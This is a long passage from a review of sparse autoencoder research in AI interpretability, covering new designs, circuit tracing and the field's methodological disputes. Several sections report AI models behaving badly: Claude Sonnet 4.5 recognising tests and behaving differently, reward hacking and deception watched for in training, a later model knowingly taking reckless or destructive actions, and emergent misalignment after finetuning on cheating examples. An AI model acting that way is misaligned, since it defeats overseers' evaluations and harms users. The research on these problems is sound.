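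Bussmann and colleagues tested Matryoshka SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and on a small model trained on children's stories. They showed less absorption than other SAEs and did better at sparse probing and at removing a chosen concept, but their reconstruction was slightly worse. According to *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, DeepMind later included Matryoshka SAEs in Gemma Scope 2.

The Matryoshka design is only a partial repair. Its smallest dictionaries are narrow and therefore prone to hedging, so *Feature Hedging* proposed a modified version. In Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data, where features occurred with uneven frequencies, the Matryoshka design was one of the three that recovered only 7–9% of the features. It found somewhat more of the moderately common features but missed some of the most common.

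### Do SAEs learn hierarchies of concepts?

The Matryoshka design assumes that concepts form a hierarchy, with general ones above specific ones. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) worked out what such a hierarchy should look like and tested several SAE designs on images.

They set requirements for both the meaning of the latents and their behaviour. A latent for "tennis", for example, should be more general than its child "tennis racket", and the various children of "tennis" should resemble one another. Whenever the racket latent is active, the tennis latent should be active too. The researchers measured this as

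$$P(\text{parent active} \mid \text{child active})$$

which is 1 in a perfect hierarchy and falls when the child absorbs the parent.

They also looked for a milder fault, which they called soft absorption, in which the parent latent stays active but weakens as the child strengthens. This is a fault because stronger evidence of a tennis racket should not make an image look less like tennis. They tested for it by checking whether a parent's activation rises with that of its most active child. Checking only whether a latent is on or off would miss it.

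Grandien and colleagues found that the latents were generally a reasonable basis for a hierarchy, but both kinds of absorption systematically damaged it. They describe this as a fundamental tension for future designs to address.

### Replacing the encoder

Several researchers investigated whether the encoder was causing SAEs' poor results. An SAE's encoder estimates which latents are present in an activation in one quick step. Sparse coding, an older family of methods, instead searches for the best combination of latents separately for each input.

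Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, published in October 2026, used this idea throughout training. Their method, ConSDL, has no encoder. For each activation, it searches for the values $\mathbf{a}$ that solve

$$\min_{\mathbf{a}\ge 0}\ \tfrac12\|\mathbf{x}-W_{\text{dec}}\mathbf{a}-\mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}\|_2^2+\lambda\|\mathbf{a}\|_1$$

The penalty makes the nonzero values too small, so ConSDL recalculates them without the penalty. It then updates the directions in $W_{\text{dec}}$ and repeats the process with new activations. An extra term makes it less likely to use two nearly identical directions on the same input. These steps take more computation than a single pass through an encoder.

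The researchers first tested existing SAEs on artificial data with 768 dimensions and about 60 active features per vector. With 3,072 equally common features, the directions that standard ReLU and TopK SAEs learned had an average similarity of 0.98 with the true ones. With 12,288 features, the average fell to 0.37 for ReLU and 0.18 for TopK. Korznikov and colleagues' SAEs had failed in a particularly crowded setting, with 20 active features in only 100 dimensions, and nobody knows which setting best resembles a real model. The ranking of designs also varied between settings, since TopK was by far the best in Korznikov and colleagues' tests but did worse than ReLU here with 12,288 features.

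Choi and colleagues then kept each SAE's directions and replaced its encoder with a search. This helped a lot when the SAE had learned good directions, but it could not make up for bad ones. In the smallest setting, the correlation between estimated and true feature values rose from 0.83 to 0.98 for the ReLU SAE. In the largest setting for the TopK SAE, where the directions were bad, the correlation stayed at 0.02.

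The search gave much better results when used from the start of training. ConSDL recovered nearly all the true features in all 16 artificial settings. In four vision and language settings with real models, its results were more consistent across seeds than the average of six SAE designs, by 17.6% for directions and 35.9% for latent values. The comparison was not with the best SAE design. In the artificial tests, methods that were more consistent across seeds also recovered more of the true features, but consistency does not prove correctness, since a method can make the same mistake every time.

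*Stop Probing, Start Coding*, an earlier paper from 2026, had reached a similar view of the encoder. It found that an SAE's directions were poor by themselves but made a good starting point for sparse coding, while the encoder was a much less useful starting point. In a small artificial task with 100 features, starting from a TopK SAE's directions gave a correlation with the true values of 0.87, which rose to 0.94 after five rounds of further learning. Starting from random directions gave 0.30 and took about 50 rounds to catch up. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the performance and stability of SAEs both depend heavily on the details of training.

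### A theory of features

All these repairs assume that a model has definite features for an SAE to find. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) asked what would follow from that assumption. All three had worked on the position paper about discovering unknown concepts.

They assume that a model represents a text $x$ as $f(x) = A\,z(x)$, where the columns of $A$ are directions and $z(x)$ lists how strongly each feature is present, with at most $K$ features present at once. They prove that if texts exist for every combination of features, no other dictionary can describe all texts exactly with a smaller $K$, and one with fewer directions must use at least $2K$ features on some text. Such features are "atomic" in the sense that any other exact description is less efficient.

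Their example is someone who always sees a tree beside a pavement and invents one word for both. That person would have to combine the word with a second one for "no pavement" to describe a tree alone. Separate words for "tree" and "pavement" work better once the two can appear apart.

In practice, SAEs have fewer latents than a model has features. Peng and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a good enough SAE will learn the most common atomic features, and that larger SAEs will add rarer ones without losing those already found. They tested this on two models that turn whole texts into vectors, using SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents:

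- About 70% of the latents in SAEs of size 4,096 had a match in every larger SAE.
- SAEs trained on different kinds of text shared 26–59% of their latents. With principal component analysis, an older method for finding directions, the overlap was mostly 0% and never more than 15%.
- In hierarchies of place names, species and word beginnings, the two largest sizes were best at recovering concepts at every level. Some general concepts faded as SAEs grew and then returned in still larger ones.

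The last result suggests that a general latent lost to absorption in a medium-sized SAE may come back in a larger one. This seems to conflict with Paulo and Belrose, who found less agreement across seeds in larger SAEs. Both results can be right if common features are stable and larger SAEs add many rare ones that vary with the seed. This would fit Gerasimov and colleagues' finding that unstable latents are active less often. But the comparison is loose, because Peng and colleagues studied vectors for whole texts, while the seed studies looked at individual tokens.

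The theory also applies only to SAEs whose error is close to the lowest possible, which training may not achieve. Korznikov and colleagues built their artificial data from atomic features, and a perfect dictionary would have had no error. Three SAE designs still left about a third of the variance unexplained, and training failed to find the atomic features.

### Whether the repairs closed DeepMind's gap

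No repair is known to have closed the gap with dense probes on a downstream task, which was DeepMind's criterion. Bussmann and colleagues showed that Matryoshka SAEs were better than other SAEs at probing, which is easier than matching dense probes. In the 113-dataset study, newer designs brought no significant improvement. ConSDL's main results concern consistency and the recovery of known features, and those of Peng and colleagues concern whether SAEs agree with one another.

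Some of these designs might do better on DeepMind's test. Part of the problem there was that SAEs lost information in reconstruction, and sparse coding might reduce that loss. In Choi and colleagues' smallest artificial setting, replacing a ReLU SAE's encoder with a search raised the explained variance from 66% to 89%. Matryoshka SAEs might lose more information, because they give up some reconstruction accuracy to protect general concepts. Researchers could test both predictions using open models and public collections of harmful requests, but none are known to have done so.

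## Laboratories and companies that kept using SAEs

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind continued to use or release SAEs and transcoders after March 2025, although no repaired design had matched dense probes. They mostly used these tools to investigate why a model behaves as it does, rather than to detect harmful requests. A successful investigation shows that a tool can help, but only a comparison can show that a simpler method would not have done as well. Goodfire's work and the data-analysis toolkit paper include such comparisons, while the large laboratories mainly reported what they found using the tools.

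### Anthropic's search for a hidden objective

Nanda and Marks had both discussed an Anthropic study in which teams searched for a language model's hidden objective. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) describes the study as a challenge in which some teams used SAEs to find a problem they had not been told about and trace it to the training data.

The study also included a strong non-SAE baseline, the semantic search that Marks had discussed. That search requires access to the training data, while an SAE requires access to the model's activations.

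### Tracing a model's steps

On 27 March 2025, the day after DeepMind's post, Anthropic published two long papers based on transcoders. They came out too soon to have been a response to DeepMind. Callum McDougall, who co-wrote both papers, later led the writing of a DeepMind report on SAEs, so the two companies' researchers were not entirely separate groups.

An SAE can show which concepts are present at one point in a model, but not how one leads to another. To study the steps in between, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used a cross-layer transcoder (CLT). It stands in for the model's MLP blocks, the parts of each layer that process every token separately. A CLT latent reads the residual stream $\mathbf{x}^{\ell}$ at one layer $\ell$:

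$$\mathbf{a}^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\,\mathbf{x}^{\ell})$$

It can then contribute to the MLP output at that layer and at every later one. The CLT's estimate of the output at layer $\ell$ therefore adds up contributions from all the layers so far:

$$\hat{\mathbf{y}}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell'\to\ell}\,\mathbf{a}^{\ell'}$$

An ordinary transcoder covers a single layer, so a concept that builds up over several layers may need a latent in each one. A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) can represent it with one latent, which makes the model's steps easier to follow.

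The researchers trained CLTs with up to 10 million latents on a small 18-layer model and up to 30 million on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. To see how much a CLT captured, they ran the small model with the CLT in place of its MLP blocks. With the largest CLT, the model predicted the same next token as the original in 50% of cases, excluding tokens that the original got wrong or that were easy to predict. Single-layer transcoders did worse.

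A substitute that is wrong half the time is a poor guide to any particular answer. For each prompt they studied, Ameisen and colleagues therefore added the CLT's errors back in and fixed the model's attention patterns, which control how information moves between tokens. The substitute then gives exactly the original output, and the effect of one latent on another is a simple product. If latent $s$ has activation $a_s$ and is connected to latent $t$ with weight $w_{s\to t}$, the total input to $t$ is

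$$h_t = \sum_s a_s\, w_{s\to t}$$

where the sum also includes the prompt's tokens and the error terms. To take invented numbers, a latent that makes the model say "Austin" might receive 3 from latents for Texas, 2 from latents for capital cities and −1 from the errors, for a total of 4. Drawing each contribution as an arrow produces an attribution graph. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so the researchers prune the graph. At their usual settings, this removes about nine-tenths of the nodes and loses about 20% of the behaviour the graph explains.

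Adding the errors back in produces the exact match, so the match does not prove that the graph is right. The original model could reach the same output by other steps. The graph also does not show why attention moved information from one token to another.

### How Claude found a rhyme

The companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), applies the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. In the paper's best-known example, the model completes a rhyming couplet, ending the second line with "rabbit" to rhyme with "grab it" in the first. The graph showed that latents for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Lindsey and colleagues had expected the model to choose a rhyme only when it reached the last word.

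They tested this by turning down those latents and turning up one for "green", at a single token position each time. The change affected the final word only when they made it at the line break. This is good evidence that the model had chosen a candidate word in advance, since the test changed the original model and not just the substitute.

The researchers found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Either the model does not always plan, or the cross-layer transcoder lacked latents for the missing words. The attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they presented their case studies as successes rather than as a typical sample.

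The investigation may not have needed a CLT. A linear probe trained to predict the coming rhyme from activations at the line break might also have revealed the planning, but the researchers would first have had to think of looking there. With the graph, they could find the planning without expecting it there, which is the graph's main advantage over a probe. Ameisen and colleagues compared CLTs with single-layer transcoders and with the model's own neurons as building blocks for the graphs. They thought the CLT's clearer graphs justified the large amount of compute it required, but acknowledged that either alternative could produce useful insights.

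Later work found a fault specific to CLTs. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, presented at ICML 2026, used a toy model that performs logical operations in known steps. The CLT could replace a long chain of steps with a sum of short chains that gave the same answers, and common sparsity penalties favored this replacement.

In another of Anthropic's examples, Claude 3.5 Haiku is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas and answers "Austin", and the graph shows that it first identifies Texas. In principle, a CLT could use fewer latents by connecting Dallas directly to Austin, but the graph would then hide the middle step. Lindsey and colleagues confirmed the step by replacing the Texas latents with ones for California, after which the model answered "Sacramento". The fault found in the toy model is therefore less of a concern for this example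 than for a graph that shows no middle step. There is also preliminary evidence that single-layer and cross-layer transcoders can imply very different explanations of the same behaviour in real language models.

Other organisations took up the method quickly. Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream* announced open CLTs for small Llama and Gemma models and a video course taught by researchers from Anthropic, DeepMind and Goodfire. In *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, Goodfire tried the method on a simple mechanism that researchers already understood.

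### SAEs in Anthropic's safety tests

Anthropic also uses interpretability in its pre-release tests of models and publishes the results in documents called system cards. One concern with Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025, was that the model might behave well because it recognised that it was being tested.

Anthropic's researchers looked in Claude Sonnet 4.5 for "features" related to artificial or test-like situations. Anthropic usually uses that word for the latents of SAEs and transcoders, but the model's system card describes a mix of supervised and unsupervised methods, so SAEs may not account for every result. According to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*, the features became active when the model was given a series of emails designed to tempt it into blackmail. When the researchers suppressed these features, the model mentioned being tested much less often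 and in some cases misbehaved more, but it still behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models.

The features were much less useful for predicting individual answers. In an experiment reported in the *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, Anthropic gave the model prompts that offered it an opportunity to misbehave. The researchers averaged each feature's activation over a transcript, added up the averages, and checked whether the total predicted what the model did. The total weakly predicted both misbehaviour and remarks about being tested. The link was weaker still when they repeated the analysis on the prompts alone, which was a better test of cause because the model had not yet written anything that could activate the features. Anthropic concluded that the features explained a small share of the variation in each behaviour.

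Anthropic nevertheless recommended that examining a model's internals become a standard part of safety testing before release. In its conclusions, it reported what the investigation found about Sonnet 4.5 but did not claim that SAE features had done better than simpler methods.

The evidence that Anthropic used SAEs is more direct for Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model. *White-Box Interpretability*, a third-party summary of part of the system card, describes an SAE trained on activations about two-thirds of the way through the model. Its latents had labels such as "strategic manipulation", "security bypass" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". Anthropic looked for the latents that influenced an answer by using gradients to estimate how much a small change in each one would alter the output.

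Anthropic also used the SAE to monitor training. *Section 4b*, from the same set of summaries, describes an automated system that identified latents for concepts such as deception, distress and reward hacking (getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring). The system then regularly sampled training transcripts to check for these concepts.

Here Anthropic had named the concepts in advance, as DeepMind had with harmful intent, so a dense probe for each concept might have worked as well or better. That Anthropic used an SAE as a monitor suggests it found the SAE practical, but not that the SAE was more accurate than probes.

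In the same card's section on overly aggressive actions, Anthropic examined features for "transgressive action". Anthropic also reported that interpretability analyses of a later model, Claude Mythos 5, indicate that the model is aware its actions are transgressive when it takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal. The company did not specify in its summary which analyses it used. If they relied on latents, Templeton and colleagues' warning about the latent for lying also applies to them.

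### OpenAI and the toxic persona

OpenAI made its most detailed case for SAEs in June 2025, in a paper by Wang and colleagues on emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues had found this effect when they finetuned GPT-4o to write insecure code and it also gave malicious answers to unrelated questions. Wang and colleagues produced the same effect with bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. When they asked a model trained on incorrect car advice for quick ways to make money, its suggestions included robbing a bank.

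To find out what had changed inside the model, Wang and colleagues used an SAE with 2.1 million latents. Their method, called model diffing, compares a model before and after finetuning:

1. Run both versions on a set of questions that can reveal misalignment. The researchers used 44.
2. Calculate how much each latent's average activation has changed. For latent $i$, this is $\Delta_i = \bar{f}_i^{\,\text{after}} - \bar{f}_i^{\,\text{before}}$. The researchers kept 1,000 latents with large increases.
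3. Steer the original model with each of these latents. The researchers kept the ten that caused the most misalignment while leaving no more than 10% of answers incoherent.
4. Read the texts that activate those ten most strongly.

The latent with the strongest effect was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, and on chat prompts meant to get past a model's refusals by giving it a character to play. The researchers called it the "toxic persona" latent. Turning it up made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers, and turning it down made the misaligned models behave better. Several of the other latents responded to sarcasm, including sarcastic bad advice.

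This suggested an explanation for emergent misalignment. GPT-4o had learned many kinds of character from its original training text, and finetuning on bad answers strengthened the characters who would give such answers, along with their other habits. Some evidence for this did not depend on the SAE. After training that rewarded bad advice, OpenAI's reasoning models sometimes described themselves as having a "bad boy persona" in the thinking they write out before answering.

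The SAE was trained only on activations from GPT-4o's base model as it processed pretraining text. The lack of chat data evidently mattered less here than in DeepMind's probing experiment, perhaps because the relevant characters came from the pretraining text.

### What the latents added

Among the models OpenAI compared, the change in the toxic persona latent's activation perfectly separated the misaligned models from the rest. The activation also rose substantially when only 5% of the training examples were bad, whereas misalignment didn't appear in OpenAI's ordinary evaluation until 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad.

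Wang and colleagues proposed using such latents as an early warning. The result gives this limited support, since the latent detected something the evaluation had missed. But the models trained on 5% bad data still scored 0% for misalignment, so the rise indicated bad training data more than it predicted how those models would behave.

Wang and colleagues also found that the toxic persona latent could signal problems beyond the original one. They finetuned GPT-4o on examples of cheating in programming tests. The finetuned model scored 0% on the main evaluation, but it had become more deceptive in other tests, and the latent was more active than in a comparison model. However, some models finetuned on answers written by people gave both misaligned and incoherent responses even though the latent was not very active. The researchers thought those models had a different problem.

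They wrote that SAEs had helped them make progress more quickly than "simpler representation engineering approaches", though they offered this as an impression from the project, not a measured result. The claim is plausible, because the SAE quickly gave them a ranked list of concepts to investigate. When they used only the finetuning data, without the 44 questions, the toxic persona latent and three sarcasm latents were still among the top 100. Someone who did not yet know about the misalignment might therefore have found these latents, but only by reading through the list.

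Soligo and colleagues nevertheless found a direction with similar effects using a simpler method. They subtracted the average activations on aligned answers from those on misaligned answers. Adding this direction to a normal model's activations made the model misaligned, and removing it from several misaligned models made them better behaved. The researchers also found separate directions for particular kinds of misalignment. Their method needs examples of both aligned and misaligned answers, whereas the SAE supplies directions in advance, along with texts that help to explain them.

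No one has run a comparable test of the early-warning result. One could measure activity along Soligo and colleagues' direction in the models trained on 5% bad data and see whether it rises as clearly as the latent's activity did. The comparison would be fair because OpenAI also used models already known to be misaligned to choose its latent.

Later studies support parts of the explanation. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) repeated the comparison of latents before and after finetuning in several models. In all of them, latents for sarcasm, manipulation, role-play and jailbreaks became more active, while latents for refusal and empathetic language became less active. The patterns were clearest in the middle layers. However, most of the 200 latents with the largest changes had no apparent connection to alignment and concerned things such as prompt structure.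 A researcher who did not already know the problem would have had to pick out the important latents from this list.

Identifying the latents involved in emergent misalignment has not provided a reliable way to prevent it. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a study in which Ustaomeroglu and Qu penalised misalignment latents during finetuning, but the model learned to bypass the penalty by its second pass through the data. A similar penalty on a direction obtained without an SAE also failed, so the difficulty is not specific to SAEs. The most effective remedy in OpenAI's paper was ordinary finetuning, which needed only a few hundred good examples to restore a misaligned model's behaviour and required no interpretability.

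Wang and colleagues acknowledged that their case was relatively easy because they already knew about the misbehaviour, could measure it automatically, and were comparing models separated by only a short finetuning run. Even so, they wrote that the project had made them more positive about SAEs. One of them, Dan Mossing, had also co-written OpenAI's study of SAE probes for monitoring GPT-4o.

### Why DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2

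Google DeepMind itself released new SAEs but did not present this as a reversal. In *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, from December 2025, its interpretability team repeated that it had deprioritised fundamental research on SAEs and linked to its reasons. The team hoped the new collection would still be useful to other researchers.

In the technical report, *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) describe the release as a response to a "surge of recent work" that used SAEs to study how models work, citing Anthropic's cross-layer transcoders in particular. They say they are interested in analysing large circuits and using SAEs to debug strange behaviour, among other things, but are "less excited about fundamental research into new SAE architectures". This is consistent with the March 2025 post, which had kept SAEs in the team's toolkit. The report gives no count of papers to support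 "surge", so it does not establish whether SAE research grew or shrank after DeepMind's announcement.

The collection is much more extensive than the first Gemma Scope. It covers the base and chat versions of Gemma 3 at five sizes, ten models in all:

| Tool | Coverage |
|---|---|
| SAEs | Three places in every layer of all ten models, most with about 16,000 or 262,000 latents |
| Larger SAEs | Four layers of each model, with up to about 1 million latents |
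| Single-layer transcoders | Every layer of all ten models |
| Crosscoders | Four layers of each model, analysed together |
| Cross-layer transcoders | The two smallest sizes, 270 million and 1 billion parameters |

DeepMind said that building Gemma Scope 2 involved storing about 110 petabytes of data and training more than a trillion parameters, according to Open Source For You's *Google DeepMind Open Sources Gemma Scope 2*.

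The team also applied lessons from its earlier work. Strengthening its March 2025 penalty on frequently active latents eliminated every latent active on more than 10% of tokens. The team also finetuned the SAEs for the chat models on conversations that included Gemma's own replies.

The collection's least sparse SAEs have an L0 of 90 to 150, and Google DeepMind recommends 30 to 60 for most people looking for latents related to a behaviour. Less sparse SAEs made better probes in earlier studies, so these values may be too low for anyone who wants to repeat DeepMind's probing comparison on Gemma 3.

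McDougall and colleagues evaluated the new tools mainly on reconstruction, sparsity and automated descriptions of latents. They also built attribution graphs for one prompt and found, as Anthropic had, that cross-layer transcoders needed fewer latents than single-layer ones to account for the same share of the model's output. These tests compare sparse methods with one another. The report does not include the comparison that had led to the March 2025 decision, between SAEs and simple baselines on downstream tasks. Its list of open problems includes whether suitable tasks can be found for that comparison and how well SAEs would perform on them.

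## Researchers who changed methods and the dispute over why

By the end of 2025, several researchers who had built or tested SAEs were working on other methods. Most of these methods are older than DeepMind's March 2025 post, and the reasons researchers gave for the change mostly concern what the methods can do. Both facts are reasons to doubt that the post caused the change.

At least one researcher announced such a move before DeepMind did. In a comment on Google DeepMind's December 2025 post, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the researcher linked to their own post from almost a year earlier, *Why I'm moving from mechanistic to prosaic interpretability*. They wrote that they had struggled at the time to express more than a general sense that ambitious interpretability was not working out.

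### Splitting weights instead of activations

SAEs break up a model's activations, which reflect what it is representing at one moment, while parameter decomposition breaks up its weights, the fixed numbers that determine what it does with any input. Dan Braun, Lucius Bushnaq, Lee Sharkey and colleagues introduced a method of this kind, Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition, in January 2025. It is designed to split the weights into components that add up to the original weights and are as simple as possible, so that only a few are needed for any one input.

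Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey published a cheaper version, Stochastic Parameter Decomposition, in June 2025. It writes each weight matrix $W$ as a sum of very simple matrices:

$$W = \sum_c \mathbf{u}_c \mathbf{v}_c^\top$$

Each component reads one direction, $\mathbf{v}_c$, and writes to another, $\mathbf{u}_c$. Suppose a layer doubles its first input and reverses the sign of its second. Its matrix splits into one component that doubles and one that reverses the sign. If the input is (3, 0), the second component outputs zero, so removing it leaves the layer's output at (6, 0). An SAE trained on the layer's outputs could find the two directions, but it would not show that the layer doubles one number and reverses the sign of the other.

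To find out which components matter for an input, the method predicts an importance $g_c$ between 0 and 1 for each and multiplies the component by

$$m_c = g_c + (1-g_c)\,r_c$$

where $r_c$ is a random number between 0 and 1. A component with an importance of 1 always stays at full strength, and one with an importance of 0 can shrink by any amount. Training keeps the importances low while requiring the model's output to stay the same, so only components that the input does not need can have a low importance.

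The method requires the components to add up to the original weights, a safeguard against losing information that is missing from SAEs. This requirement does not guarantee that people can understand the components, and both papers demonstrated their methods on toy or very small models, much smaller than the nine-billion-parameter model in DeepMind's test.

DeepMind's announcement cannot have caused this line of work, which began two months earlier. Sharkey and Bushnaq, then at Apollo Research, did know DeepMind staff, having worked with them on the review by Sharkey and colleagues. The June version came after the announcement, but the stated reasons for it were that the first method required a lot of computation and was sensitive to settings.

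### Asking a model about activations

An activation oracle is a language model finetuned to answer questions about activations. Researchers insert activation vectors from the model under study at placeholder positions in the oracle's prompt and add a question in ordinary language, such as whether the model is hiding something. They train the oracle on many activations paired with questions whose answers they know, and hope it will then answer kinds of questions that were not in its training data.

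In December 2025, Adam Karvonen and colleagues published their work on activation oracles, which they presented as a simpler and more general alternative to specialised interpretability techniques. Karvonen, who had co-written the paper on Matryoshka SAEs, is a clear example of an SAE researcher who took up another method. His co-authors included Kantamneni and Marks, who had been on different sides of the argument about probing.

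This line of work also began before the announcement. Pan, Chen and Steinhardt introduced LatentQA, which trains a language model to answer questions about activations, in December 2024. DeepMind's results may still have encouraged more people to join this work, but publication dates can't show whether they did.

An oracle gives a researcher a sentence instead of a list of latents to interpret. But that sentence may be a plausible guess based on what the oracle learned in training, and it has no parts to inspect. The researcher also has to think of a question, though it can be as open as "what is unusual here?". An SAE provides candidate concepts without needing a question.

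### Probes and steering vectors

Nanda's own change of mind is the best documented. In an 80,000 Hours interview recorded in July 2025, he said, "I have become a big convert to probes." He called them simple, boring and effective, and wanted them as one of several safeguards. Probing is much older than SAEs, and safety researchers outside Google DeepMind were also using it before the March post, as in Apollo Research's work on deception probes from February 2025.

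Steering vectors provided DeepMind's team with its favourite example of a simple method succeeding. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour in its existing tests fell unexpectedly to 0%, apparently because the model recognised the tests. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic then took activations $\mathbf{h}$ from two contrasting prompts, one about being tested and one about talking to a real user, and subtracted the difference while the model ran:

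$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} - \alpha\,(\mathbf{h}_{\text{test}} - \mathbf{h}_{\text{real}})$$

This vector is the activation difference from AxBench, with one example on each side. According to Google DeepMind, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%, and SAEs did not beat the vector. The team admitted that in 2024 it would have expected SAEs to make it easier to steer against such an abstract concept.

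DeepMind's account gives no figures for the SAE side of that comparison. The 8% should also be interpreted cautiously because, as DeepMind's team noted, a vector meant to remove awareness of testing might contain concepts related to misalignment and so cause the bad behaviour itself, though the team did not think this had happened. The team also reported that several vectors stopped the model from mentioning tests without leading to blackmail, so the result depended on the choice of vector.

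Estimates of how many researchers changed methods are rough. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) estimates that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time researchers work on "pragmatic interpretability", which relies on simple tools such as probes and steering. That figure does not separate people who had left SAEs from people who had never used them.

| Method | What a researcher must supply | Relation to the March 2025 post |
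|---|---|---|
| Parameter decomposition | The model's weights and sample inputs, but no labels | Began two months before |
| Activation oracles | Training questions with known answers, then a new question | Main paper nine months after, but the approach began before |
| Dense probes | Labelled examples of a chosen concept | Much older |
| Steering by activation difference | Contrasting prompts or texts | In use before |

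### Hendrycks's case against mechanistic interpretability

The announcement had a more visible effect on arguments about the field. In May 2025, Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott cited it in an essay, *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*. They argued that the attempt to explain AI models through their smallest parts had produced almost nothing useful.

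According to the essay's opening sentence on the website of AI Frontiers, the magazine that published it, DeepMind's researchers had deprioritised work on SAEs. In the newsletter version, DeepMind had deprioritised "its work on mechanistic interpretability", but the website's wording is correct because the March decision concerned only SAEs.

Hendrycks and Hiscott's theoretical argument was that advanced models are too complex for a short explanation to capture their behaviour. They pointed out that meteorologists do not predict the weather by following every molecule, and psychologists do not explain a person's behaviour neuron by neuron. An advanced model's weights fill terabytes, while a person can work with perhaps a paragraph of explanation. If a paragraph could capture the model's behaviour, they reasoned, developers could presumably have built a far smaller model. They concluded that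 a short explanation must leave out unusual cases, which are often where the risks arise.

This is a good argument against a short explanation of an entire model, but a weaker one against a short explanation of one behaviour, which may depend on a small part of the model. For example, one sentence is enough to describe Anthropic's finding that Claude 3.5 Haiku, when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, identifies Texas before answering Austin. But the point about unusual cases still applies, because an explanation that works on typical prompts can fail on a rare and dangerous one.

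Hendrycks and Hiscott also pointed to the field's record. Besides SAEs, they discussed:

- pictures of what makes a neuron in an image classifier respond, which were often abstract or mixed several concepts;
- saliency maps, which Marks had also used as a warning;
- a neuron in the language model BERT that seemed to have a clear meaning on one dataset and a different one on another;
- a months-long DeepMind study of the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla, whose explanation held up less well when the format of the task changed slightly.

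These cases show that researchers have often trusted an attractive explanation too early. But some are weaker evidence against reverse engineering than others. Saliency maps, for instance, do not try to describe a network's mechanism. The essay also predates much of the work that its critics would now cite, including OpenAI's study of the toxic persona latent.

Hendrycks preferred representation engineering, which he had helped to develop. It finds patterns of activity across many neurons that correspond to high-level properties such as honesty, then strengthens or weakens those patterns. He and Hiscott credited the method with making models more honest, more resistant to attacks and less able to use dangerous knowledge.

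DeepMind's experiment fits this preference to some extent. The dense probe that beat the SAEs uses a direction across many neurons, and researchers found it by starting from a property they cared about. But an SAE latent is also such a direction, so the two approaches differ mainly in whether they choose directions using labels or contrasting examples, or using a sparsity penalty. Directions chosen from examples also do not always beat simple alternatives. In AxBench, for example, the activation difference scored low on steering.

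### Replies to Hendrycks

The opening post of the LessWrong thread *SAE vs. RepE* asked why the two approaches could not both be useful. It cited the Golden Gate Bridge latent and Anthropic's Dallas example as signs that SAE latents capture at least some concepts.

One reply defended SAE research but questioned the second of those examples. Anthropic's researchers had multiplied the China latents by 8 and the Texas latents by −2 to make the model answer as if the prompt were about China instead of Texas. The commenter thought that a clean Texas latent should only need to be set to zero. A negative value pushes the model away from Texas and everything linked to it, which may hide that the latents had not separated the concepts properly. The commenter still admired the paper and thought its claims were careful.

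The same commenter saw little value in applying SAEs to another model or problem without baselines. They recommended fixing known faults, comparing SAEs with strong alternatives, and using SAEs to test whether models really represent concepts as directions. They also hoped for methods that find a model's functions without labels, and mentioned parameter decomposition as a candidate. DeepMind's team had given similar advice in March to people who kept working on SAEs.

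A reader of the newsletter described an experiment in which their group finetuned a three-billion-parameter Llama model on Marcus Aurelius's *Meditations* and studied 15 SAE latents linked to the change. Removing 13 of them one at a time barely affected the model's predictions. The group then sorted latents that tended to be active together into five clusters, and three of the clusters had two to seven times the effect of the strongest single latent. If the result holds, researchers can use SAEs to find the kind of broad pattern that Hendrycks favours. However, the evidence is a reader's summary of one small study, and the clusters might have larger effects simply because they contain more latents.

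Christopher Potts, a Stanford linguist who co-wrote AxBench, answered sceptics of the whole field in August 2025 in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025). He pointed out that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built, so they should be easier to understand than living things, which biologists have not given up trying to understand. This is a fair reply to the claim that the task is hopeless, but it does not answer the argument about the length of explanations, because complete access to a system does not make its explanation short.

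Potts accepted one criticism, conceding that he knew of no success that convinced him interpretability was making AI safer. When a version of GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic, people noticed from the model's behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the training and instructions. As far as the public knows, neither step required finding a circuit or a latent.

### DeepMind gives up on full reverse engineering

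At the start of December 2025, DeepMind's team announced that it had moved from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely to what it called pragmatic interpretability. It also encouraged other researchers who shared its goals to do the same, whereas in March it had not asked anyone outside the team to change direction.

*Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* lists two of the earlier outside critics, Josh Engels and Bilal Chughtai, among the post's authors. Engels had co-led the 113-dataset study at MIT, and Chughtai had worked on the deception probes at Apollo Research.

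The team gave several reasons for thinking that full reverse engineering was still far out of reach:

- Models may spread overlapping concepts across several layers, which makes them harder to separate.
- Modern systems write long chains of thought, use tools and sample their words at random, so one answer involves many runs of the model.
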